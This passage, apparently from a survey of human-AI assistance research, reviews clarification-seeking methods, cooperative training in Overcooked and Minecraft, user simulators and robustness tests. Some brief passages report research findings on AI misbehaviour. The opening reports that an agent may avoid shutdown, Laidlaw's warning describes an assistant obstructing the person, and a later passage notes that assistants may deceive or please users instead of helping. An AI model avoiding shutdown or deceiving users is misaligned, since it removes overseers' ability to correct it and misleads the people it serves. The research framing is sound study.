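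*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions earlier assumptions about learning, pointing out that an agent may not value learning, and that even if it does, it may not be certain of learning the person's real preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the agent knows things the person doesn't, the best joint strategy sometimes requires the agent to avoid being shut down, even if the person is perfectly rational. For instance, an agent might know about a backup that the user can't see, and expect the user to veto a harmless deletion. Letting the two communicate a limited amount can make the agent defer less, although it never lowers their joint reward.

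### When one action can settle the matter

A person can correct an agent only if the agent interprets their actions as corrections. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot could end up building the wrong shape whatever the person did, because it assumed the person acted as if working alone. In July 2026, they also proposed fixing this by having the robot assume that the person chooses each action partly for how a simpler robot would interpret it.

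In the folder version, only a type-A user might start by deleting, so a type-A user who knows the agent is watching has a reason to delete first. Sorting first then signals type B, and an agent that reasons this way becomes certain the user is type B after one sorting action, even if it initially gave that a 25% probability.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this strategy is optimal under two conditions. Once the person accounts for the robot's reaction, every goal must have distinct best actions, and using those actions as signals must sacrifice no reward. Finding the strategy then takes no more computation than planning for a known goal. The proof assumes perfectly rational players in the limit, and the only test was a simulation with two block shapes.

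The remedy can also misjudge more users when they don't think about what their actions signal. Suppose 75% of users are type A and half of them happen to sort first. The new agent misjudges that half, or 37.5% of all users, while the old agent misjudges only the 25% who are type B. However, any user can steer the new agent by choosing the right first action, while type-B users had no way to correct the old one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac emphasise this control and argue that it is useful even when the robot's model of the person is inaccurate.

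### Asking at a guaranteed success rate

Calculating the value of information requires trustworthy probabilities, which language models often lack. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses past cases to correct for this. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal, KnowNo decides whether the robot should ask which one they mean.

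The language model lists four possible next steps, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five. The developers have already run the model on past tasks with known right answers and recorded an error score for each task, equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

Suppose developers have 99 past tasks and want the agent to succeed 90% of the time. They score each task as one minus the probability the agent gave to the correct option, then take the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.8, KnowNo rules out every option with a probability below 0.2. If the agent gives deletion 90% and keeping 10%, only deletion remains, so it acts. At 70% and 30%, both options remain, so it asks the user to choose.

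The remaining options include the right one at least 90% of the time, however inaccurate the model's probabilities are. A system with a worse model has to ask for help more often. In planning tests for a kitchen robot, KnowNo reached its 85% target with two models, but it asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

The guarantee assumes that new tasks come independently from the same distribution as the past ones. If developers calibrate the agent on office folders and a photographer then uses it on thousands of near-identical pictures, the guarantee no longer applies. The person must also answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the step. In the physical kitchen test, KnowNo chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks.

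Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is only for the average over tasks. If 10% of requests come from type-B users, an agent could fail every one of them and still meet a 90% target. The rule also counts all mistakes equally, whether they misplace one file or erase a disk.

KnowNo reduced unnecessary questions. In a food-sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps with KnowNo, compared with 72% for a method that added up the model's raw probabilities and had the same planning success. The robot completed 74% of tasks with KnowNo and 38% without any help.

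### Prompting language models to ask

Many commercial language models don't provide their internal probabilities, so developers may have to ask the model how confident it is. But a single confidence score is hard to interpret. An agent shopping for "a shirt" may report low confidence because the shop is hard to search or because the user didn't give a size, and it should ask the user only in the second case.

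In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompts the model at every step to rate its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score runs from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one that lacks critical details, and the agent must ask for clarification when the score is 0.5 or higher.

He tested the method with five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details such as a colour or an object from half the requests. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. He measured performance with F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests it asked about.

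| Prompt | F1, shopping | F1, household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's memory | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores for action and request | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The improvement is large, but an agent that asked about every request would score about 0.67, because half the requests were incomplete. The new prompt scores no better than that on household tasks and much worse on shopping tasks, where GPT-5.1 asked about just one in ten incomplete requests.

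The extra reporting may also distract the model. Average success across all of Matsnev's tests fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the new one. In some failed runs, the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the task itself.

### Training them to ask

Training can reward a question for what its answer reveals. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to watch another agent serve simulated customers in τ-bench, a test set in online shops and airlines. After each of the agent's actions in the shop or airline system, the small model either asks the customer a question or stays silent. Its reward is

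(log probability of the customer's true goal after the answer − log probability before the question) / length of the goal in tokens

During training, the model earned a reward of 0 for staying silent and a negative reward for asking a question that made the true goal look less likely. A simulated customer revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so the model couldn't earn rewards with vague ones.

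Across five agents, the trained model's questions raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. The trained model's gains are small in absolute terms, at fewer than three of the 50 airline tasks and two of the 115 shop tasks per agent. There was also little room to improve. For example, most of one agent's failures had causes other than an incomplete request. It succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the trained model's questions and only 18% when it had the full request from the start.

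This reward measures *information gain*, which differs from the value of information. A question about how to name the subfolders could earn as much as one about whether to delete anything, because the reward doesn't depend on what is at stake. It also doesn't subtract anything for the time the customer spends answering.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer questions about financial tables, some of which are ambiguous because, for example, they don't mention a year. The reward for *when* to ask is as follows:

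| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The reward for *how* to ask measures how much the user's reply raises the log probability of the correct answer. A frozen copy of the model calculates this probability so the scoring standard doesn't shift during training. When the model being trained did the scoring instead, its final answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

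The table shows results on 1,952 test questions. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt lets the model choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the "when" reward | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
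| CIGAsk without the "how" reward | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |

Without the "when" reward, the model rarely asks, and without the "how" reward, its answers after asking are less accurate. The first three methods use a model that wasn't trained on the task, so part of CIGAsk's lead over them comes from that training. Even with both rewards removed, CIGAsk scored 0.683.

CIGAsk still interrupts many people unnecessarily. It asks for clarification on 26% of clear questions, and because only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, roughly six in ten of its requests go to users who had already said enough. Its training also requires both labels showing which questions are ambiguous and a simulated user who always cooperates.

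### The harm from too many questions

Extra questions can make an agent worse at its task. The model that always asked first scored lower than the one that never asked. Deng and colleagues also varied how many questions the agent could ask a customer. The success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that redundant exchanges fill the agent's record of the conversation and distract it.

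These experiments can't measure how much real people mind being asked questions, because simulated users don't lose patience. Developers still have to estimate that annoyance, which grows quickly with repetition. If each question carries a 1-point penalty and the agent asks separately about each of 20 duplicate files, the user loses 20 points for information worth 2, when one question about the whole folder would have been enough.

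Frequent questions may also make the answers less reliable. A user who has approved 19 deletions may approve the twentieth without reading it. Once that user's error rate passes 18%, an agent that is 90% confident in A does better on average by acting alone than by following the user's answer.

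## Training with hidden goals and varied partners

Developers can let an agent practise with simulated people before it meets real ones. The agent can learn when to act, wait or ask, but practice prepares it only for the wishes and habits that the simulated people have. Researchers who study assistance games give each simulated person a goal that the agent can't see, while those who study cooperative video games mostly keep the goal fixed and vary how the partner plays.

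### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants for their house-building game in Minecraft, where the person's goal may be any of more than 10^400 houses. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell holds air or one of nine kinds of block. The person sees a plan of the house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. Their shared reward rises by 1 each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and falls by 1 with each mistake.

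The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it was given the plan, but learned to build almost nothing without it. An assistant guesses badly at the start of training, and if only one guess in ten is right, each block it places loses 0.8 points on average. Standing still loses nothing, so the assistant learns to avoid building before it has learned to predict the house. The shared reward also varies with the person's actions, which makes it hard to detect with PPO when the assistant has helped.

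Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, with extra training in placing the right blocks, raised its share of the finished house to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from working so that it can do the work itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns prediction and action separately. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. Such a search needs to know the reward for each move and what will happen next, and an assistant that can't see the goal knows neither. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to estimate four things from the history of the game:

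- how likely each type of block is in each cell of the finished house;
- how likely the person is to take each possible action next;
- how promising each of the assistant's own actions is;
- how much reward the team will earn from now on.

To choose an action, the assistant simulates taking one that looks promising and draws a likely human action from its predictions. It estimates the reward, moves to the resulting situation and repeats. When it reaches a situation the search hasn't visited, it stops and estimates the future reward from there. After many simulations, it favours the actions that led to the best results.

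The estimated reward is an average over the possible houses. If the assistant assigns a 70% probability to stone in an empty cell, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. At 40% it is worth −0.2 points, so the assistant does better by working elsewhere or waiting until the person has revealed more.

After each batch of practice games, the training algorithm corrects the predictions using the real plan and the actions the simulated person took. The assistant doesn't need the plan or the reward after training, which suits the post-release situation Ghosh and colleagues describe.

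The table shows results for houses that were not in the training set. All the assistants worked with the same simulated person.

| Team | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With the best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

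AssistanceZero did just as well without search during testing, so the search was useful mainly for training the network. In a separate comparison, a version without memory made no measurable contribution to building the house.

### Choosing the simulated person

An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated person may not help a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues created eight simulated people and compared how quickly the simulated and real people could build houses alone. The table shows three of the simulated people.

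| Builder | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to maximise reward, with some randomness | 79% | 100% |
| Imitates recordings of people | 9% | 71% |
| Imitates recordings and plans ahead | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 95% |

The reward-maximising builder, which approximates the Boltzmann model, was much faster than real people. The imitator learned from 18 recorded games by five people. It predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated and made it slower than real people. Adding search to the imitator brought its speed close to theirs.

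The researchers trained an assistant with each simulated person and tested it with all the others. Assistants generally did best when trained with an imitator that plans ahead, and worst when trained with a reward-maximiser. The Boltzmann model was a poor substitute for a person over a whole game in these tests, though it may be adequate for inferring a goal from a few choices.

For the study with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant that had practised with the planning imitator in the table. Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it in four ways, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7, and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed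 significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed others like them.

This is good evidence that training against hidden goals can carry over to real people, although the study was small. The imitation-trained assistant was a weak competitor because it was trained on only nine recorded games with a human helper. Participants also had a complete plan in front of them, whereas someone who wants a tidier shared folder may not know exactly what they want until they see the result.

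### A limit on what repeated help can guarantee

In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, then the assistant sees only that action and responds. To work well together, they need a rule for which action the person takes under each preference and a rule for how the assistant responds to each action.

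The number of possible pairs of rules grows very quickly. With N preferences, H human actions and A assistant actions, there are H^N × A^H pairs. Twenty preferences and five actions for each player give about 3 × 10^17 pairs.

Over T rounds, the researchers' algorithms earn at least

(1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best pair of rules) − a term that grows roughly as T^(3/4)

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 63%. The last term's effect per round shrinks slowly as T grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is 0.1 points after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. If the two players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant rules, the term grows roughly as √T, which is only 0.01 points per round after 10,000 rounds.

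The 63% comes from diminishing returns. Once the team has settled how the assistant will respond to some of the person's actions, settling its response to one more helps only with preferences that the existing responses serve badly, so each addition tends to help less than the one before. Efficient algorithms for problems of this kind can often guarantee 63% of the best result. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm for their game can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most experts believe to be different, are the same.

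This limit applies to the hardest cases, and many real tasks may be easier. If the shared folder task has two objectives and each player has two actions, a computer can check all 16 pairs of rules.

The guarantee also depends on how the person behaves. Their preferences may change from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed before the game starts. If an agent deletes a file and the user becomes more protective of the rest, the guarantee no longer applies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when preferences can react this way. Their proof of the guarantee also requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm that seldom changes its rule, so that the assistant can keep up. Few users will behave like that, so the 63% applies better to a pair of well-matched programs than to a person with an assistant.

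### Why practising with copies fails

Recording people is slow and expensive, so many researchers train agents without human data. The simplest method is *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this success doesn't extend to cooperation.

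An agent trained by self-play expects the other player to make the best move. In one example, an agent in a competitive game chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, and earns 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. But in a cooperative game, the agent chooses a move that should earn the team 8 points, and the team gets only 1 when its partner makes a mistake.

Copies can also develop private conventions. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was ready to play, which no human partner would immediately understand.

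Carroll and colleagues tested the problem in a version of Overcooked where every dish is onion soup. They recorded about 16 games of people playing together in each kitchen. They used half the recordings to train an imitation of a human player, and the other half to train a separate imitation for testing. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the test imitation, they struggled to match a program that simply imitated people. An agent that had practised with the first imitation did much better.

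The same pattern was weaker in games with real people, where differences were significant in only some kitchens. One agent that planned its moves around an inaccurate imitation of human play got stuck and did much worse than an agent with the right human model.

*OvercookedV2* gives a simpler explanation for much of the failure in the original game. An unfamiliar partner leads the agent into situations that it never met in training, and the agent handles them badly. Training on a wider range of kitchen situations could fix this without teaching the agent anything about people.

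### Varying skill, habits and kitchens

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) replaces the copies with a varied group of partners. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), first trains 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points. Each agent settles into its own habits, such as which way to step when two players meet head-on. The researchers save every agent at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. A new agent then trains with all 96 saved versions, which never change, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

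The less skilled partners were essential. Without them in training, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with an imitation of a human player and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. Varying the design of the partners' neural networks as well did not improve results further.

In an online study with 114 people, participants scored significantly higher with FCP than with an agent trained with an imitation of human players, and they preferred FCP. The researchers had recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to train the imitation, so the result doesn't show that human recordings are useless.

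An agent that trains with a limited group of partners misses styles of play that fall between theirs. GAMMA, the method in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), generates partners that cover some of these styles. Like TALENTS, it compresses recorded play into a short list of numbers, and each new list produces another partner for the agent to practise with.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) returns to self-play but varies the kitchen layout during training. An agent can't rely on a memorised route when the pots and counters move, so it has to learn more general ways of sharing the work. Agents trained with this method, called CEC, cooperated with unfamiliar agents and with people, including in kitchens they hadn't trained in.

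### Partners who avoid certain situations

Agents trained from different random starting points can still end up playing in similar ways. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, force their training partners to differ by penalising each one for approaching a chosen state of the game. With one blocked state, the partner's reward is

game reward − α / (distance from the blocked state + a small constant)

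where α sets the size of the penalty. A partner that has to stay away from the shortest route to the pot, for example, must find another way to work. The agent in training practises with these partners half the time and with copies of itself the other half. It earns the ordinary game reward, and nobody tells it which state is blocked.

Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, would produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates how much each block would reduce the score, and selects the more damaging blocks less often as training continues. By the end, it is e⁻², or about 14%, as likely to select a block that would cut the expected score by 2 points as one that would do no harm.

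A simple test shows how badly private conventions can fail. Four agents start in the centre of a grid and score up to 1,000 points by going to four different destinations. There are 24 ways to divide the destinations among them. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with their own copies but only 77 with agents trained from other random seeds. FCP scored 236 with such partners, and state blocking scored 957.

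Kang and colleagues also compared the methods in Overcooked. Each agent played with partners trained by the same method from different starting points. Each delivery was worth 20 points.

| Method | What varies in training | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Nothing | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| FCP | Partners' skill and habits | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
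| GAMMA | Generated styles of play | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| CEC | Kitchens | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | States that partners avoid | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

Both kinds of partner were necessary. In Counter Circuit, the score fell from 168 to 38 without the partners that avoid states and to 69 without the copies.

Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, one for each combination of seven agents and five kitchens. They didn't know which agent they were playing with. Teams with the state-blocking agent scored highest in all five kitchens (p < 0.001). They also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants rated their coordination highest (p < 0.01).

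The human study is large, at 1,400 games, and the result is consistent across kitchens. But the researchers tuned the size of the penalty and the maximum number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, using the same kitchens in which they report results. An agent for a new kitchen might do worse without this tuning. One-minute games also give people little time to change their strategy or lose patience.

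### Steering a team towards what has worked

An agent that can cope with many partners may still fail to help them perform at their best. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) train an agent to move its team towards patterns of play that have scored well before, a method they call influence-based team steering.

The first step is to train a varied pool of teams. Players earn a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely, such as putting an onion where a teammate can reach it. The bonus helps in kitchens where players must complete a long chain of steps before they earn any other reward. A neural network then learns to recognise which team's play an ongoing game most resembles.

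The method uses these resemblances to estimate the quality of the current play:

quality = sum over teams of (probability that the play resembles the team × the team's score)

Suppose one team in the pool has a score of 0.9 and another has 0.4. If their respective probabilities are 30% and 70%, the quality is 0.55. If a change in play shifts the probabilities to 60% and 40%, the quality rises to 0.70 and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the 0.15 improvement. The agent loses nothing when quality falls, so the bonus encourages improvement without punishing every departure from a familiar pattern.

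Sheng and Paleja tested the agent with 30 people. Ten people each played with an agent on their own, and the other 20 played with an agent in pairs. Every person or pair played in three kitchens with three agents: the steering agent, GAMMA, and MEP, another agent trained for partner diversity. The table shows mean scores in the two settings where the differences were significant.

| Setting | Steering | MEP | GAMMA |
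|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline kitchen, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 (p = 0.039) | 173.7 (p = 0.0039) |
| Forced Coordination kitchen, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 (p = 0.035) | 423.0 (p = 0.035) |

The other four combinations of kitchen and team size showed no significant advantage. Each condition had only ten people or pairs, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The game also waited for every player before each step, which removed the time pressure that makes coordination difficult in many real tasks.

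Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that their pool of teams may not include the ways people prefer to cooperate. An agent that steers people towards high-scoring patterns could then raise the score while taking the work in a direction those people don't like.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

A household robot will meet unfamiliar people in unfamiliar homes. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) prepare an agent for both at once in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, CECP, trains six partners in constantly changing kitchens and saves a copy of each at early, middle and late stages of training. A new agent then practises with all the saved copies while the kitchens continue to change.

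CEC, which shares two authors with Zhang and colleagues' paper, had already reported trying to vary both without getting good results from standard neural networks. Zhang and colleagues add a second task, predicting the next state of the game. To do this well, the agent has to anticipate what its partner will do. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the agent's scores with unfamiliar agents.

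In a small foraging game, two players earn points by standing at the same goal. CEC did well with new goal locations but worse when it also had a new partner, and it earned only about half as much as CECP. Changing the environment had not stopped agents from forming private conventions.

Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people. Each played in one of two Overcooked kitchens with six agents, in random order. CECP scored significantly higher than all five competitors. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. Four of the competitors had trained in the kitchens used for the study, but CECP had not.

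CECP adapts to its partner's skill. In one situation, it is holding an onion, and one pot needs just one more while a nearer pot has only one so far. With a skilled partner, it uses the nearer pot and leaves the next onion to the partner. With a less skilled partner, it tends to finish the first pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. The researchers could read an estimate of a person's skill from the agent's neural network, and this estimate loosely matched people's own reports of their experience. The researchers could not find a detailed representation of what a particular partner intended to do.

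The result also raises doubts about collecting as many styles of play as possible. Zhang and colleagues measured how much partners in each training group differed in the actions they chose. The measure was 0.30 for CECP's group, about the same as FCP's 0.31 and well below the 0.43 of CoMeDi, a method designed to increase diversity. Yet people scored higher with CECP than with FCP or CoMeDi. This shows that a more diverse group doesn't guarantee a better agent, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the partners because varied kitchens and the prediction task probably contributed too.

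### Partners who want different things

Most of these partners differ in how they play, but the agent is rewarded for the same successes whatever its partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how this can go wrong. A person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes for their soup. The FCP agent adds onions anyway, which spoils the person's plan and produces a mixed soup that earns nothing.

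The FCP agent had trained with partners that had varied habits, but all had learned to make the soup that earned the most. The proposed remedy is to add training partners with hidden preferences, even if those preferences lower the game score. An agent that has trained with a partner that prefers tomatoes can learn to leave the tomatoes alone or help make tomato soup.

Later work includes some variety of this kind. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with 12 unfamiliar simulated partners that had different behavioural preferences. The agents could see only part of the kitchen, so their partner was often out of sight. The paper's agent, PIP, keeps an estimate of where its partner is and what the partner will probably do next. The table compares PIP with the best competing agent in each kitchen.

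| Kitchen | PIP | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 | 165.5 |
| Hallway | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 25.4 | 24.0 |
| Ring | 125.8 | 77.3 |

PIP clearly led in three kitchens, but its lead in Forced Coordination was much smaller than the standard error of 8.9. These scores measure the reward both players share, so they show whether an agent can work around a partner's preferences but not whether it satisfies them.

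State blocking has the same limitation. A partner that avoids part of the kitchen in effect dislikes that part, but the agent gains nothing by respecting this unless doing so also raises the game score. In the folder example, an agent rewarded for the number of files it sorts while working with a simulated user who never opens one subfolder might learn to sort that subfolder itself, even though the user wanted everyone to leave it alone.

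AssistanceZero has the opposite gap. The goal changes in every game and determines the reward, but the simulated person's habits come from recordings of just five people. A more complete training programme would vary goals and habits independently. For instance, three folder objectives and four working styles would give 12 kinds of simulated user, and the reward should depend on each user's objective.

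Some researchers avoid having to cover every goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a language-model assistant to do predictable work and leave the choices to the person, without trying to infer their goal. The method trains the assistant on the longest continuation of human-written text whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3 and each word has a probability of 0.9, the assistant would stop after 11 words, because 0.9¹¹ is about 0.31 and 0.9¹² is about 0.28. A surprising word would stop it sooner. In programming, the assistant would write routine code and leave design decisions to the programmer.

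This is safest when the person can easily undo the assistant's work. If most users delete duplicate files, for example, the assistant may predict that a user wants them deleted when that user wants every file kept.

### Training language models over whole conversations

Language-model assistants often learn from ratings of single replies. Such ratings can discourage questions, because a question delays the answer and its benefit appears only later. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by what happens afterwards. A simulated user continues the conversation several times from each candidate reply, and the method averages the scores of the resulting conversations:

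value of a reply = average over simulated futures of (score of the whole conversation, given the user's goal)

If 90% of users want duplicates in the shared folder deleted, conversations that begin with a question score higher on average than those that begin with deletion, so the assistant would learn to ask without explicitly calculating the value of information.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) varies the training more deliberately, starting with complete descriptions of what users want and withholding different parts. It also varies how much the assistant may interact with the user, so the assistant can learn to ask fewer questions when the user has little time. It then tests the trained assistants with real people, measuring both the quality of the result and the burden on the user.

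The source of the reward matters as much as the variety of users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training in which the simulated user and the judges know the user's intent, but the assistant sees only the conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar way to apply assistance games to language models. They argue that the assistant has less reason to deceive the user when the judge knows the real goal, because an assistant that only appears to succeed would score badly. A programming assistant could earn its reward from tests that the user never sees, which would encourage it to find bugs that the user might miss.

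*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user instead. After each reply, the simulated user writes private thoughts, a rating and its next message. The ratings could capture annoyance that a judge of the finished task would miss. But an assistant may also learn to please the simulated user without helping, which is the problem Laidlaw and colleagues want to avoid.

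Both kinds of reward depend on a realistic simulated user, but a language model playing a user tends to be more orderly than a person. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and become frustrated, and an assistant trained with such a model may fail to cope with them. This failure resembles the self-play problem, especially if the assistant and the simulated user are versions of the same language model and share its habits.

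Training the simulated user on real conversations makes it sound more natural, but *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that such simulators are extremely poor at pursuing their assigned goals. If a simulated user should want every file kept but drifts into asking for deletions, training rewards the assistant for the wrong behavior. The paper uses reinforcement learning to make a simulator follow its goal more closely while still sounding natural.

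Conversation records also leave out why people say what they say. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds a dataset in which users reported their reasons for sending each message and their reactions to the replies. It trains a simulated user on these reports and on ordinary conversations, then uses the simulated user to train agents. The reports provide evidence about what people want as well as how they write, although people may not always know or report their real reasons.

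## Testing with simulated people before release

An agent's training score measures how well it works with the simulated people it trained with. Before release, developers also need to know how it copes with people who behave differently and with situations that were rare in training. They can write tests for the problems they foresee, run a program that searches for other problems, and try the agent with simulated people held out of its training.

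### What an average score hides

Suppose an agent earns 10 points in 999 of every 1,000 shared folders and loses 1,000 points in the other, where it permanently deletes files. Its average is 8.99 points. A more careful agent that earns 8 points in every folder has a lower average, so developers who compare averages will release the one that deletes files. They may not know about the failure, because a test on 100 folders has about a 90% chance of missing it. If people then use the agent on 100,000 folders, the failure will happen about 100 times.

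Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, and add that people change their behaviour once an agent is in use, so developers can never sample the true conditions in advance. Trials with real people don't easily solve the problem. In the researchers' early experiments with Overcooked, people played so differently from one another that meaningful results would have required a huge number of participants.

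Two of their simulated players show that similar average scores can hide large differences in behavior. One imitated recordings of people, and the other followed a hand-designed planning procedure with settings fitted to human play. With a range of partners, they averaged 71.8 and 77.7. But in unusual kitchen situations, the imitator responded correctly only 21% of the time, compared with 81% for the planner.

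### Unit tests for odd situations and odd partners

Knott and colleagues adapt *unit tests* from software engineering, which are small checks that a program gives the right output for a particular input. Developers first list awkward situations for an agent, such as a kitchen with plates left all over the counters, or a partner who has stopped playing. They turn each situation into one or two concrete scenes in which any person with time to think would know what the agent should do. They then look for more situations by watching trained agents play and by playing with them in deliberately strange ways.

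Each scene needs several versions with the players and objects in slightly different places, because a trained agent may pass in one position and fail one square away. The researchers ran each test 50 times and counted how often the agent responded correctly within a time limit.

The tests fall into three categories. The last column of the table gives the scores of the hand-designed planner with its most capable settings.

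| What is unusual | Example | Right response | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | A pot needs an onion, and the agent is better placed to fetch it, however the partner plays | Fetch the onion | 86% |
| The partner's behaviour | The partner insists on delivering a soup, and the agent is in the way | Move aside | 95% |
| The partner's behaviour over time | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's work | 75% |

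None of the agents trained with reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The planner's high scores show that the tests are passable, so the trained agents' failures reflect real weaknesses. However, the researchers had expected the planner to do badly in the last category, because it has almost no memory and an agent should need to remember what its partner has been doing. It scored 75%, which suggests that an agent can pass many of these tests without recognising that its partner has stopped.

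Test results also differed from average reward for some training methods. Knott and colleagues tried starting each training game from a moment in a recorded game between two people, which exposed the agent to a wider variety of kitchen states. Test scores rose in almost every comparison. Average reward stayed the same for agents trained with imitations of people and fell for those trained with planners, so a developer who looked only at reward would have seen no reason to keep the change.

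Training with a mix of imitators and planners had the opposite effect, raising average reward but leaving test scores about the same as with imitators alone. The increase in reward came entirely from one of the four kitchens. The researchers suspect that reward rose because the partners they used to measure it were also a mix of imitators and planners.

Developers could write similar tests for the shared folder:

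- Two files have the same name but different contents. The agent should keep both, whatever type of user it has.
- The user is moving a file that the agent was about to move. The agent should leave it alone.
- The user has restored the last three files the agent deleted. The agent should stop deleting.

Testing is harder when a new user says only "clean up the shared folder", because the right response depends on what the user wants. Knott and colleagues discarded situations with no single right answer, but they suggest that later tests could accept any of several reasonable responses. For the shared folder, these might include asking a question or moving duplicates to a recoverable archive, but not deleting files permanently.

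An agent that passed every test could still fail in situations nobody had thought to test. Knott and colleagues present the tests as an improvement on average reward and expect developers to keep adding to them.

### Searching for people who make a robot fail

To look for failures they haven't imagined, developers can train a simulated person to make the agent fail. In a cooperative task, however, the simulated person can do this too easily. In Overcooked, for example, a partner can stand in front of the delivery counter all game, so that no agent could deliver soup. The search therefore has to rule out behaviour that real people would never show.

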